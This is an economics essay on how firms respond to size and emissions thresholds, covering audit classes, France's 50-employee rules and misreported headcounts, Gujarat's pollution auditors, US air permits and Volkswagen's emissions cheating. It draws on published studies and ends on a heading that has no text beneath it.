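German tax offices sort firms into four size classes and audit the larger ones far more often. In 2010 they audited 21.1 percent of large firms, 6.9 percent of medium firms, 3.5 percent of small firms and 1 percent of very small ones. The finance ministry publishes both the thresholds and the audit rates, so a firm could learn that moving from large to medium would cut its chance of an audit by two-thirds. Klimsa and Ullmann (2022), in *Threshold-dependent tax enforcement and the size distribution of firms*, examined the tax returns of about 2.7 million firms and found no bunching just below the thresholds, overall or in individual industries. They also found none in several alternative tests. With so many firms, they are unlikely to have missed an effect by chance.

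Klimsa and Ullmann think avoiding the thresholds is too much trouble for firms. A firm moves up a class if either its profit or its revenue passes the threshold, so it has to hold down both. It can often reduce its profit in December by bringing forward spending, but revenue is much harder to adjust. The thresholds also differ between industries and rise over time.

The gain from staying below the threshold may also be smaller than it looks. Klimsa and Ullmann cite a World Bank estimate that a firm spends about 25 hours complying with an auditor's requirements. For an honest firm, a 14-point rise in the chance of an audit would then add about three and a half hours of work a year on average. The true burden is heavier, because audits of large German firms are more thorough and must cover every year since the last one. Even so, an honest firm has little reason to turn away customers. Firms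 that evade tax have more to lose from an audit, and Klimsa and Ullmann see the incentive as strong.

In Spain, by contrast, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez found clear bunching below a single threshold of 6 million euros in revenue, above which the tax authority monitors firms more closely. Firms got below it mainly by under-reporting revenue. In Jamaica, where the threshold combines revenue with taxes paid, Tennant and Tracey found no bunching. This fits the idea that complicated thresholds discourage avoidance, but the three countries differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't establish it.

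From 2011, a Norwegian company could go without an auditor if it had no more than 5 million kroner of revenue, 20 million kroner of assets and 10 employees. Revenue was nearly always the limit that decided whether a company qualified. Lyngstadås and Mauritzen (2023), in *Adults in the room?*, compared charts of company revenue before and after the rule began and saw no bunching at the revenue limit.

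This is weaker evidence than the German result. The check was a preliminary step in a study of dividends, made by looking at charts of 2,866 companies. A modest excess would be hard to see in those charts. The companies also had little to gain from staying below the threshold. An audit cost a small company roughly 14,000 to 20,000 kroner a year, at most 0.4 percent of revenue at the threshold, and some companies that qualified for the exemption kept their auditor anyway.

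### Why firms avoid some thresholds and ignore others

The Norwegian and American audit rules are similar in kind, but the American one cost far more, and only the American companies bunched. Miglino and Roma compared thresholds within one country, Italy, using the same measure of size. They found a 29 percent excess below the revenue line at which sole proprietors lose their flat tax. The excess was only 2 to 4 percent at the lines where small firms lose simplified bookkeeping and quarterly VAT payments, and there was none where the only change was a more detailed financial statement. They estimated most of the costs from the bunching itself, so those estimates can't confirm that cost explains it. But the ranking is what one would expect if it did, since losing a favourable tax rate costs a proprietor more than preparing a more detailed statement.

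In the same Italian data, the excess varied with the measure of size. The duty to appoint statutory auditors also begins at 4 million euros of assets and at 20 employees. The excess of firms just below the line was 8.6 percent for assets but only 1.3 percent for revenue, perhaps because assets are easier to adjust. For headcount it was 13 percent, though this was harder to distinguish from noise. Klimsa and Ullmann cite a similar result by Bernard and colleagues, who studied audit and disclosure thresholds and found that firms managed their assets and headcount but not their revenue.

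To stay just below a threshold, firms also have to know where it is. The Danish bank customers who faced secret thresholds showed no sign of splitting their payments. But the German case shows that publishing a threshold is not enough to cause bunching.

Colombia is evidence against the view that complicated thresholds prevent bunching. Its thresholds differ between agencies and change every January, much as the German ones differ between industries and rise over time, yet the Colombian spikes are among the largest ever measured. The most likely reason is that a German firm has to control its sales and profit for a whole year, whereas a Colombian official only has to write down an estimate. The official can also probably find the thresholds easily, because each agency has to state its own in its annual purchasing plan.

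## Are the firms really smaller, or do they only say so?

French employers, like the Colombian officials, report their own figures, and the spike at 49 employees appears only in the headcounts they declare on their tax returns. Economists took the spike to mean that French firms avoid growing, and used it to calculate what the rules cost the country.

### The duties that begin at 50

The rules changed little between 2000 and 2015. According to Askenazy and colleagues, a firm that reached 50 employees had to:

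- hold elections for a works council, give it premises and a budget of 0.2 percent of the wage bill, and consult it before steps such as large redundancies
- give each elected council member 20 paid hours a month for council work
- set up a health and safety committee
- share profits with staff if the return on equity exceeded 5 percent
- draw up a plan to save jobs or help people find new ones before dismissing ten or more staff within 30 days
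- report all its labour contracts to the authorities every month
- from 2010, reach an agreement or draw up a plan on gender equality

If the employer and staff could not agree on how to share profits, the authorities imposed a minimum payment:

payment = ½ × (wages ÷ value added) × (profit − 5 percent of equity)

In a firm where wages make up half of value added, the staff would receive a quarter of the profit above the 5 percent line.

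The duties also took effect after different lengths of time. A firm had to set up a works council once it had spent 12 months of the past three years at 50 or more full-time equivalents, but it had to share profits after only six months of the financial year at that size.

### What economists inferred from the spike

Garicano and colleagues treat the rules as a tax on labour that only firms with 50 or more workers pay, plus a fixed cost. In their model, better managers run larger firms, and without the rules the number of firms would fall smoothly with size. On a chart with logarithmic scales, that pattern is a straight line. The tax makes some firms stop at 49. It also makes every firm above the threshold hire fewer people, which lowers the whole line beyond 50. The size of that drop gives the tax:

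1 + tax = (height of the line above 50 ÷ height below 50)^(−(1 − θ)/(β − 1))

Here β is the steepness of the line, about 1.8, and θ describes how quickly output grows with staff. At their preferred θ of 0.8, a drop of about 9 percent implies a tax of 2.3 percent of wages. The implied tax depends heavily on θ, falling to 0.7 percent when θ is 0.9 and rising to 5.9 percent when θ is 0.5.

The estimated fixed cost is minus 94 percent of one worker's annual pay. A firm that reaches 50 employees therefore faces a net cost of about a fifth of an average annual wage, or roughly 6,700 euros. The cost to the country is much larger because the tax also falls on all bigger firms.

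Garicano and colleagues estimate that cost at 3.4 percent of GDP, but more than half of it comes from their assumption that French wages fall by only 70 percent of what would be needed to avoid job losses. They chose that figure to match the gap between French and American unemployment. Under this assumption, the rules also destroy about 140,000 jobs. If wages could fall freely, the loss would be 1.3 percent of GDP. Nearly all of that would be the cost of complying, which they count as waste, and lost output would be only 0.02 percent of GDP.

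Gourio and Roys explain the same spike differently in *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation*. They model the rules as a one-off cost that a firm pays the first time it reaches 50 employees, plus a payroll tax in each period it is above the threshold. They estimate the one-off cost at about a year of an average employee's salary and the payroll tax at only 0.04 percent. In their model, removing the rules would raise productivity by around 0.3 percent, or less if it is easy to start new firms. Garicano and colleagues object that a firm has no reason to avoid 50 again once it has paid a one-off cost, yet firms that had recently been above the threshold still bunched at 49.

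Both studies rely on the size that employers declare. Garicano and colleagues allow for errors in it, but only random ones.

### Rebuilding each firm's headcount

Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier had already noticed in *L'impact des seuils de 10, 20 et 50 salariés*, their 2010 study of French size thresholds, that tax and social security data disagreed. They could not explain the difference and used the tax data. Askenazy and colleagues investigated it by recalculating the number of employees that each employer should have declared for 2002 to 2015. Social security files give the start and end dates of every job, so they could count the people employed on the last day of each quarter and take the average, as the tax form requires. The distribution of the recalculated firm sizes is smooth at 50 employees.

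Two records of a firm's size rarely agree exactly. Even at sizes where no rule begins, only 10 to 20 percent of French firms declared exactly the size rebuilt from independent records, so counting every mismatch would greatly exaggerate the cheating. A better test is whether understatement becomes more common at the threshold. The share of firms that understated their size rose there from about 50 percent to about 70 percent, which suggests that roughly one in five firms just above 50 employees understated their size because of the threshold.

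The details also support this. The share of firms that left out exactly one employee jumped at a rebuilt size of 50, and the share that left out two jumped at 51, which in each case gives a reported size of 49. The pattern continued at larger sizes, with smaller jumps still visible among firms more than 20 employees over the threshold.

Askenazy and colleagues also considered whether the declarations might be right and the rebuilt figures wrong. If the spike at 49 employees were real, random errors in the rebuilt figures would make some of those firms appear to have 50 employees and others 48. There should then also be a jump in firms that seem to overstate their size by one, but the researchers found none.

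The social security record lists temporary workers under their agency and not the firm where they work, so the firm size rebuilt from it is, if anything, too low. The record is also hard to falsify. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, note that employers face heavy fines for each wrong or missing entry, and that payroll software has had to produce the file automatically since 2006. A similar comparison with independent measurements exposed misreporting by pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

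### Why a false declaration works

In practice, the duty to set up a works council followed the size firms declared to the tax office, so firms could gain by understating it, even though the duty legally depends on a different count, in full-time equivalents. Among firms with a single site, the share with a works council jumped from about 25 percent to 60 percent when declared size reached 50, but did not jump when the reconstructed full-time equivalent size reached 50. More than half of the firms with about 70 full-time equivalents had not reported a works council election. Profit sharing showed the same pattern.

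The legal employee count is hard to calculate. It weights part-time staff by their contracted hours and fixed-term staff by how much of the past year they were present, and it leaves out apprentices and anyone replacing an absent colleague. Staff representatives can see the register of employees, but it does not list part-timers' hours. Only an auditor appointed by the works council had a right to all the information, so at a firm without a works council, nobody could prove that the firm was required to have one.

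Unions and employees therefore relied on what they could find online. Business information websites show a size class for each firm, such as 20 to 49 employees, taken from the accounts the firm files with the commercial court. Those accounts normally repeat the figure on the tax return.

Officials did little to check the headcounts that firms declared. Labour inspectors could have demanded the data, but Askenazy and colleagues went through thousands of pages of the inspectorate's reports and found no sign that it checked firm size. The tax office had little reason to check, because the declared headcount generally does not affect a firm's tax, and a false one brings no fine. A local business tax introduced in 2010 does use headcount, but the fine is only 200 euros for each worker left out. INSEE, the national statistics office, trusted the declared figures so little that from 2008 it replaced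 them with other data where it could.

A case that reached France's highest civil court shows how slow the remedy was. A firm had not shared its profits for 2005, claiming it had fewer than 50 employees. It later accepted a works council, whose auditor recalculated the earlier headcounts in 2009. For November 2004, the council's auditor counted 50.31 workers and the employer's auditor counted 49.98. The court sided with the council's auditor in 2017.

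### What is left of the cost estimates

Garicano and colleagues had considered misreporting as an explanation and rejected it. They pointed to heavy fines, possible prison sentences and 2,190 government inspectors, about one for every hundred firms with ten or more employees. They also argued that it is hard to hide a worker who has a contract and pension rights. These are good reasons to trust the social security records. But a firm with 60 workers can register all of them for social security and still declare 49 on its tax return, without hiding anyone from the inspectors.

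They also found that investment per worker is unusually high just below 50 workers, which they took as a sign that firms were buying machines instead of hiring. Misreporting could produce the same pattern, because a firm with 60 workers that declares 49 appears to invest 22 percent more per worker than it does. A 2025 study for the French government's advisory body France Stratégie used headcounts from social security data and found no particular rise in capital per worker between 30 and 50 employees (Mikayelyan, Moura and Zbalah, *Comment se comportent les entreprises à l'approche des seuils d'effectif ?*).

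A better defence is that Garicano and colleagues also ran their model on social security data and got similar results. They explain that their estimate depends mainly on the lower line beyond 50, and less on the spike. This protects the estimate from misreporting, but the lower line is weaker evidence of the rule's effect than the spike. The line could be slightly lower across hundreds of sizes simply because the true distribution was never quite straight, but a spike at exactly 49 is hard to explain without the rule.

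Askenazy and colleagues do not offer their own estimate to replace the 3.4 percent. They accept that managers who understate their firm's size probably find the rules costly, or at least believe they are. But they doubt that the cost to the economy can be inferred from managers' behavior, because a manager may avoid a works council to keep from sharing power, even if the council would not hurt the firm.

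There is some direct evidence on costs. Firms that declared just under 50 employees made about 6,400 euros of profit per worker, compared with 5,300 euros for those that declared 50 or more. For a firm of 50 people, the gap is 55,000 euros a year. The researchers attribute about 40,000 euros of it to works councils and profit sharing, and stress that much of this money goes to workers.

Their calculation appears to contain a mistake. They put the works council's budget at 29,000 euros, but 0.2 percent of a wage bill of about 1.45 million euros is 2,900. With that correction, the two duties explain about 30,000 euros, a little over half of the gap. Lost subsidies could account for some of the rest. Firms may also take on debt to reduce their profits once they have to share them.

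Firms that understate their size seem mainly to delay the duties. Firms that declared 49 employees grew about as much in rebuilt headcount the following year as firms that declared 50 or more. The firms that understated their size had previously been growing faster than the others. Ten years later, they were almost as likely as the others to be above 50, by both declared and rebuilt headcount.

### Signs that some firms do hold back

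The best evidence for a real effect concerns innovation. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen matched French firms to their patents from 1994 to 2007. The share of firms with a patent rises with firm size, dips just below 50 employees, and then rises more slowly.

They also looked at how firms respond when their export markets grow for reasons outside the firms' control. A firm that already sold cars to China, for example, gained when Chinese demand for cars took off. Among about 20,000 manufacturing exporters, growing markets generally led to more patents, with a stronger effect for larger firms. Firms that declared 45 to 49 employees responded much less. The rules seem to have discouraged only minor innovations, perhaps because a firm that expects a breakthrough to take it far beyond 50 employees has less reason to worry about the threshold.

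Aghion and colleagues use declared size, but misreporting does not easily explain the dip in patenting they find just below the threshold. Larger firms patent more, so if some of the firms declaring 49 employees are really larger, the group should patent more than its declared size suggests. Misreporting could still produce the dip if the firms that understate their size mostly patent rarely. Repeating the test with rebuilt headcounts would show whether it does.

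Their estimate for the whole economy is much less secure. They calculate that the rules act like a 2.6 percent tax on profits, reduce innovation by 5.7 percent and cut annual growth from about 1.7 to 1.6 percent. The tax comes from comparing how steeply patenting rises with size on each side of the threshold:

slope above 50 ÷ slope below 45 = (1 − tax)²

The two slopes are 1.709 and 1.801, a ratio of 0.949. The gap between them, 0.092, is smaller than the standard error of the second slope alone (0.105), so the data are compatible with no tax.

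The journal version of this paper appeared after Askenazy and colleagues' study, but its review of earlier research omits the social security evidence. It attributes the unusually visible French spike to strict enforcement by many officials and strong unions, which is close to the opposite of what Askenazy and colleagues found.

Mikayelyan and colleagues found a fainter sign in the social security data for 2015 to 2022. There is no pile-up just below 50, but when they fitted a straight line to firms with 12 to 29 and 71 to 150 full-time equivalents, they found about 4,400 more firms than expected between 30 and 49. If all of them had grown past 50, France would have had 15 percent more firms above the threshold in 2018.

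Firms in this range also grew a little more slowly. Of those with 46 to 49 full-time equivalents in 2015, 39 percent had reached 50 three years later, while 48 percent of those with 56 to 59 had reached 60. Managers may start to slow their hiring long before they reach the threshold. But the excess depends on assuming that the line is straight, and a slight natural curve would also produce an excess. Mikayelyan and colleagues call the effect modest and say it could have other causes.

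They also looked for ways firms might grow without passing 50 employees, such as joining or creating a group of companies, or using more trainees and apprentices. Neither became more common near the threshold. They had no suitable data on subcontracting, but earlier research found that French industrial firms subcontracted work to avoid thresholds between 1984 and 2003.

### After the 2019 reform

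The PACTE law of May 2019 was meant to make thresholds less of an obstacle, and its supporters cited the work of Garicano and colleagues. Since January 2020, most duties tied to size begin at 11, 50 or 250 employees. A firm generally takes on new duties only after five consecutive years at or above a threshold, and a single year below it restarts the five-year period. Most thresholds now use one headcount, which the social security agencies calculate and send to each firm, but the older count in the labour code still determines when a firm needs a staff council. The law also raised the threshold for some duties, including a contribution to housing aid, from 20 employees to 50.

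The reset creates a new way to avoid the rules, because a firm that has spent four years above 50 can escape them by dropping to 49 in the fifth. El Guerrab, Brial and Pancher warned parliament in *Amendement n° 520* that this would encourage firms to plan avoidance over several years. They proposed shortening the period from five years to three, but nobody moved the amendment.

The spike in the tax data has since shrunk. Mikayelyan and colleagues count 1,213 firms that declared 49 employees in 2018 and 537 that declared 50. They also track the ratio of firms declaring 50 or 51 employees to firms declaring 48 or 49. With no threshold, this ratio would be a little above 0.9. It was 0.38 in 2017 and then rose every year, to 0.45 in 2019 and 0.52 in 2022.

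Mikayelyan and colleagues suggest that the five-year rule made employers less anxious about declaring their true size. They also point out that since 2018 employers have received an official headcount to copy. The second explanation fits the timing better, because the ratio began to rise two years before the new rules took effect.

The reform had no clear effect on firms' true sizes. The social security data show no clustering of firms just below 50 employees before or after it, and the small excess of firms with 30 to 49 employees did not shrink. Firms of all sizes grew faster after 2020, which Mikayelyan and colleagues attribute mainly to a strong job market. Politicians still treat the threshold as a barrier to growth. A French Senate bill, *Proposition de loi tendant à relever de 50 à 100 salariés*, would raise it to 100 employees.

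### Armenia and Delhi

Tax audits can serve as the independent record when no second register exists. In Armenia, a comparison with audit results attributed 60 to 100 percent of the bunching in firms' tax returns to under-reported income. At most 40 percent was therefore a real response, compared with about two-thirds among Pakistani wage earners, whose employers also report their pay. Auditors count only the hidden income they find, so audits are more likely to understate evasion than exaggerate it.

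In Delhi, firms bunched below the turnover thresholds that determined how they had to file their VAT returns. Some under-reported their turnover and others shifted it. Shifted turnover is harder to classify, because the sales are genuine but the firm has moved them out of the total that counts towards the threshold.

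## Do polluters report emissions just under the limit?

Researchers could check the headcounts that French employers declared against a second record of each firm's workers. Factory emissions usually leave no such record, so the only way to check a pollution reading is to take another soon afterwards. Economists did this in the Indian state of Gujarat and found that many readings just under the legal limit were false. In the United States, thousands of plants lawfully stay under a pollution threshold by accepting a cap on their emissions, but regulators often can't tell whether a plant keeps to its cap.

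### Auditors chosen by the factory

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered factories with a high potential to pollute to submit an environmental audit every year. An audit team visits three times a year, for about a day each time. It samples the wastewater and the gas in the boiler chimney, and reports to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The factory chooses and pays the audit firm.

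*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes safeguards that look strict on paper. Auditors need relevant degrees and must renew their certification every two years. A team may audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm may audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator can strike off auditors who file inaccurate reports, and it can close a polluting plant or cut off its water and electricity.

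A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $850 at the time), but plants paid about 24,000 on average. Auditors and plants both said a report could cost as little as 10,000. Auditors could hardly take all the required samples at that price, so they probably made up some of the readings. Many of the most reputable auditors had cut back or closed their audit business because they could not make a profit on accurate reports.

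### What the experiment changed

The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, the two largest cities in the state. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a new audit system for 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 carried on as before. The new system differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so a plant could not shop for a lenient one.
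- Auditors received a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund, instead of a fee negotiated with the plant.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' visits, half of them within six days. Auditors knew that this could happen but not when.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate third of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the middle third 40,000 and the least accurate third 35,000.

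The colleges also took readings at plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' figures with independent ones in both groups.

The gap was largest where the plants hired their own auditors. For particulate matter, the soot and dust from boiler chimneys, these auditors reported that 7 percent of plants were over the limit. The independent readings put the figure at 59 percent. The false readings were also concentrated in a narrow range, between 75 and 100 percent of the limit:

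| Audit system | Share of auditors' readings in this range | Share of independent readings in this range |
|---|---|---|
| Plant chooses and pays the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Researchers assign and pay the auditor | 39% | 14% |

The independent readings did not bunch just below the limit, as they would have if plants had cut their emissions to that level. Auditors may have preferred a figure slightly under the limit because it looked more believable than a very low one. The new system reduced the excess just below the limit from 54 percentage points to 25, so some auditors still seem to have altered their readings even when they faced re-checks.

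*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, the team's summary for policymakers, reports that across all pollutants, 29 percent of readings under the old system falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or 80 percent. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more accurately at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that paid them, so their false readings were not due to a lack of skill.

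Plants also polluted less under the new system, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how much plants differ. Duflo and colleagues also describe this as a 28 percent reduction. Most of it was in water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations, compared with 0.05 for air pollution. For example, the wastewater's average biochemical oxygen demand, a standard measure of organic pollution, was about 150 milligrams per litre under the new system and about 300 under the old one.

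The dirtiest plants made the reductions. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, and almost 10 percent of plants had their water or electricity temporarily cut off in the year before the experiment. A plant slightly over the limit faced much less risk from an honest audit. Auditors' reports therefore clustered around the legal limit, while real emissions responded to the higher level at which the regulator punished plants.

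### What the Gujarat experiment can and cannot show

Because the researchers assigned plants to the two systems at random, the new system very likely caused the differences in both reports and pollution. But they introduced auditor assignment, central payment and re-checks together, and added the accuracy bonus for the same plants a year later, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each part contributed. The higher fee alone may have mattered, because the old fee of 24,000 rupees did not cover the cost of taking the samples.

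Most of the gap between the auditors' and the colleges' readings under the old system probably came from the auditors. Plants might also have run more cleanly on the day of an audit than a few days later, when the colleges came, which could make an honest auditor look dishonest. But plants under the new system had the same opportunity, and the gap there was much smaller.

Each year, about 30 percent of plants in each group filed no audit, and the regulator left many of them unpunished. But about six months after the last audit visit, independent teams measured emissions at 89 percent of the plants under the new system and 84 percent of those under the old one. Nearly all the plants they didn't measure had closed. The reductions had therefore lasted for some months, but a single round of sampling can't show what plants emitted between visits.

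The researchers also tested whether more government inspections would reduce pollution. In a larger group of about 960 plants, they raised inspections from 1.4 to 3.1 a year at half of them. The regulator cited these plants for more than twice as many violations, but it did not close them or cut off their utilities significantly more often. Their pollution was 0.10 standard deviations lower, with a standard error of 0.08, which is too uncertain to distinguish from either no effect or the 0.21 reduction under the new audit system. The experiment therefore does not prove that honest audits work better than extra inspections.

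Duflo and colleagues estimate that the new system would cost about $580 more per plant each year and that the reduction in pollution is worth about $7,275 per plant. They based the value of cleaner air and water on pollution charges in China and Colombia, and they call the result tentative. They also think the reform would matter less at the largest polluters, whose auditors are mostly engineering colleges with reputations to protect.

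The new system also depends on honest re-checks. If a regulator repeated fewer visits to save money, bribing the people who repeat them would become cheaper. Gujarat officially adopted the reforms in January 2015.

### American plants that promise to stay small

The US Clean Air Act places its strictest permit requirements on "major sources" of pollution. A plant is generally a major source if it emits at least 100 tons a year of a regulated pollutant, 10 tons of a single hazardous pollutant or 25 tons of several hazardous pollutants combined. The thresholds are lower in places with poor air, such as the Los Angeles area, where the threshold for two pollutants is 10 tons.

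A plant can also be a major source because of what it could emit. A boiler that runs only in winter could run all year, so its potential emissions may exceed the threshold even if its actual emissions do not. The owner can avoid major-source status by accepting an enforceable limit in the plant's permit. The permit may cap emissions, production, operating hours or fuel, or it may require the plant to run equipment that removes pollution. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) calls such a plant a synthetic minor source.

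The EPA Office of Inspector General counted 27,498 synthetic minor sources in 2019, compared with 12,282 major sources (*EPA Should Conduct More Oversight of Synthetic-Minor-Source Permitting*, 2021). Researchers who study bunching usually have to estimate how many firms a threshold has affected. Here the permits identify them, because each synthetic minor source would be above the threshold without its cap. If a plant keeps to its cap, it is really limiting its emissions, and the air is cleaner than it would be if the plant ran at full capacity.

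Whether a plant stays under its cap can depend on how well a piece of equipment works. One natural gas site had potential emissions of 1,127 tons a year of volatile organic compounds, which help to form smog. The permit assumed that an enclosed flare would destroy 95 percent of them, leaving 56 tons. If the flare destroyed less than about 91 percent, the site would pass the 100-ton threshold. A 2014 EPA study of eight sites found one flare that was destroying only 60 percent. At a site permitted to emit 95 tons, the same fault in one of four flares would push emissions over the threshold in about six days.

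The office, which is the EPA's internal watchdog, reviewed 30 permits for 16 natural gas facilities in Colorado and Oklahoma. Of the 523 limits in these permits:

- 96 lacked the documents needed to check the figures behind them
- 55 lacked enough monitoring to show that control equipment worked as well as assumed
- 26, all in Oklahoma, did not say how to determine compliance

Because these methods are missing, a company whose usual calculation shows that it has exceeded the limit can switch to one that shows it has not. Both states had inspected all 16 facilities on schedule, but the permits limited what inspectors could check. For the flares, most permits required the operator to confirm that the pilot light was on and to look for smoke. Neither check shows whether a flare destroys 95 percent of the gas or 85 percent.

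Colorado officials replied that the flares reach 95 percent most of the time in field tests. The EPA pointed out that many gas sites have no electricity to run continuous monitors, but it agreed to all five of the office's recommendations after the office reworded one. As of May 2024, the EPA had completed none of them.

Many wood pellet plants, which turn trees into fuel for power stations, had permits that simply limited them to less than 249 tons of emissions a year, one ton below the threshold that applied to them. A federal court had ruled in 1988 that such blanket limits are unenforceable in practice. In 2018 the Environmental Integrity Project, a nonprofit, examined 21 pellet plants and found that seven had exceeded their permit limits. The EPA Office of Inspector General reports that Louisiana later required two plants to get major-source permits after further testing.

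### The plants closest to the threshold

A cap just below the threshold leaves little room for error. The EPA therefore asks state and local agencies to list every synthetic minor source whose permit allows emissions between 80 and 100 percent of the major-source threshold. It calls these plants SM-80s and recommends that agencies fully inspect each one at least once every five years.

Of the 31 largest agencies, only the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality and California's South Coast district, which covers the Los Angeles area, reported having no SM-80s. The EPA Office of Inspector General concluded in *The EPA Did Not Ensure that Two of the Largest Air Oversight Agencies* (2024) that both probably had many.

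In 2006 the EPA's regional office counted about 200 SM-80s in Texas, and the state agreed, but Texas left them out of its later inspection plans. The regional office asked again in 2013, Texas refused, and the next review, in 2017, did not mention the subject. A manager in Texas told the watchdog that the state took this silence as approval.

The watchdog's staff then looked through 167 of about 66,000 files on minor sources in Texas and found 18 plants that appeared to have been SM-80s at some point. Texas had not visited 11 of them between 2017 and 2022. The staff chose the files by judgement, so the sample can't show how many SM-80s Texas has.

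South Coast told the EPA that it had no SM-80s, but it gave the watchdog a spreadsheet of 219 plants with caps at or above 50 percent of the threshold, 109 of which it had marked as at or above 80 percent. South Coast had not inspected 27 of the 109 within five years and had last visited two of those in 2008.

The spreadsheet also allows a rough test for bunching. It lists 110 plants with caps between 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, or about 37 for every ten percentage points, compared with about 55 for every ten points between 80 and 100 percent. Small plants normally outnumber larger ones, so one would expect the opposite pattern without a threshold. A plant has reason to choose a high cap, because a lower one gives up production for no legal benefit. But the evidence is weak, since the watchdog's account does not give the exact caps, and a plant with caps on several pollutants may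 count as near the threshold because of only one of them.

South Coast and the EPA's regional office disputed the finding. South Coast calls these plants "conditionally exempt" and said the EPA had never clearly told it to treat them as SM-80s. The regional office said 41 of the 109 had closed, but South Coast's own records showed inspections at some of them years after their supposed closure. In 2016 the regional office's permit staff had reviewed 14 South Coast permits and identified ten SM-80s, but the enforcement staff continued to accept that there were none.

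The EPA mainly argued that its guidance is not binding, so no law requires either agency to list its SM-80s. Its lawyers knew of no provision that lets the EPA require states to inspect them, but said the EPA could try to create one through a new regulation. The EPA also objected to the claim that the two agencies' choices had put the public at greater risk. The watchdog had not measured any emissions, so it could not show that any plant had exceeded its cap.

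The EPA agreed in principle with most of the nine recommendations, but it promised only to work with the two agencies and update their plans where appropriate. In July 2024 the watchdog considered all nine unresolved.

### When major polluters may become minor ones

A related dispute concerns plants that emit hazardous pollutants, such as benzene, which causes cancer. Major sources of these pollutants must meet strict standards modelled on the best-controlled plants in their industry. Under the EPA's "once in, always in" policy, in force from 1995 to 2018, a plant subject to these standards had to keep meeting them even if its emissions later fell below the threshold.

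The EPA withdrew this policy in January 2018, and in 2020 it adopted a rule that lets a plant reclassify at any time after limiting its emissions. In September 2024 it narrowed the rule so that plants regulated because of seven especially persistent pollutants would have to keep meeting the strict standards even after reclassifying.

Congress voided this restriction in June 2025 through *Public Law 119-20* (2025). The EPA's *Congressional Review Act Revocation of 2024 Review of Final Rule Reclassification* (2025), signed that December, restored the 2020 rule. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Once In Always In Guidance for Major Sources* lists the restored rule as in force in February 2026. Lawsuits against the 2020 rule were still before a federal appeals court then.

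The rule's effect on pollution depends on how much a plant already emits. Suppose a plant emits 12 tons a year of a hazardous pollutant, and the threshold is 10. Under "once in, always in", its owner has no regulatory reason to cut emissions to 9 tons, because the same standards would still apply. Under the 2020 rule, the owner can escape those standards by making that cut. Senator Shelley Moore Capito used this argument when she voted to void the 2024 restriction, according to *Chairman Capito Votes to Repeal Biden Era Rule Prohibiting Reclassification*, a statement from her office. But she described the restriction as covering every major source, when it covered only plants regulated for the seven pollutants.

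Now suppose the strict standards have already cut another plant's emissions from 40 tons to 2. If that plant reclassifies, it can run its control equipment less and let emissions rise to just under the 10-ton threshold.

The EPA acknowledged this risk in 2023. Earthjustice (2023), an environmental law group, quotes the agency's concern that plants "can obtain PTE [potential to emit] limits just below the major source thresholds" and save money by cleaning their emissions less.

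When the EPA adopted the 2020 rule, it estimated that emissions would rise by 919 to 1,258 tons a year. Earthjustice and five other groups consider this far too low because it leaves out the long-term effects of plants letting their equipment deteriorate or switching to dirtier materials. By 2023, plants of 46 kinds had reclassified, including 23 that make wood furniture and 16 that generate electricity. The EPA knew its list was incomplete, because some plants had not sent in the required notice. Comparing each plant's emissions before and after it reclassified would help show whether the EPA's estimate was too low.

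### Cars designed around a cut-off

Carmakers respond to thresholds too. In the United States, a new car rated below 22.5 miles per gallon is subject to the gas guzzler tax, which starts at $1,000 and rises in steps to $7,700 for the least efficient cars. Sallee and Slemrod (2012) found in *Car Notches* that car models cluster just on the favourable side of steps like these, which suggests that carmakers adjust their ratings precisely.

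A small change to a car, such as different tyres, can move its rating by a few tenths of a mile per gallon. Such a change may save fuel on the road as well as in the test. But carmakers run most of the official tests themselves, and the EPA repeats only some of them, so the bunching in ratings can't show how much fuel the cars really save.

Japan's fuel-economy rules created a different problem because they set easier targets for heavier cars, and the targets fell in steps. Suppose a 1,190-kilogram car had to travel 18 kilometres on a litre of fuel, but a 1,200-kilogram car only 17. A carmaker that could not reach 18 might find it cheaper to add 10 kilograms than to improve the engine.

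Ito and Sallee (2018), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, found that many Japanese car models weighed just enough to qualify for an easier fuel-economy target. When the government moved the weight cutoffs, models clustered just above the new ones. They estimate that the rules made about 10 percent of models heavier, by an average of 110 kilograms. These cars actually weighed more, which works against the purpose of the rule because extra weight makes a car burn more fuel. It also makes the car more dangerous to people in other cars.

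### Volkswagen

Volkswagen manipulated the test itself by selling diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests from signals such as steering wheel position, speed and the length of the drive. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test and turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog.

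The laboratory tests accurately measured what the cars emitted in the laboratory, so repeating them would have given the same results. The deception was discovered after researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. In 2014 they reported that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in the laboratory.

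Volkswagen first blamed technical problems and recalled cars to fix them. California's regulator tested the repaired cars and found that their emissions were still too high. In September 2015 the company admitted to using the software, which it had installed in about 11 million cars worldwide. It pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States in 2017 and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

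## Can a company influence which legal schedule its drug falls under?

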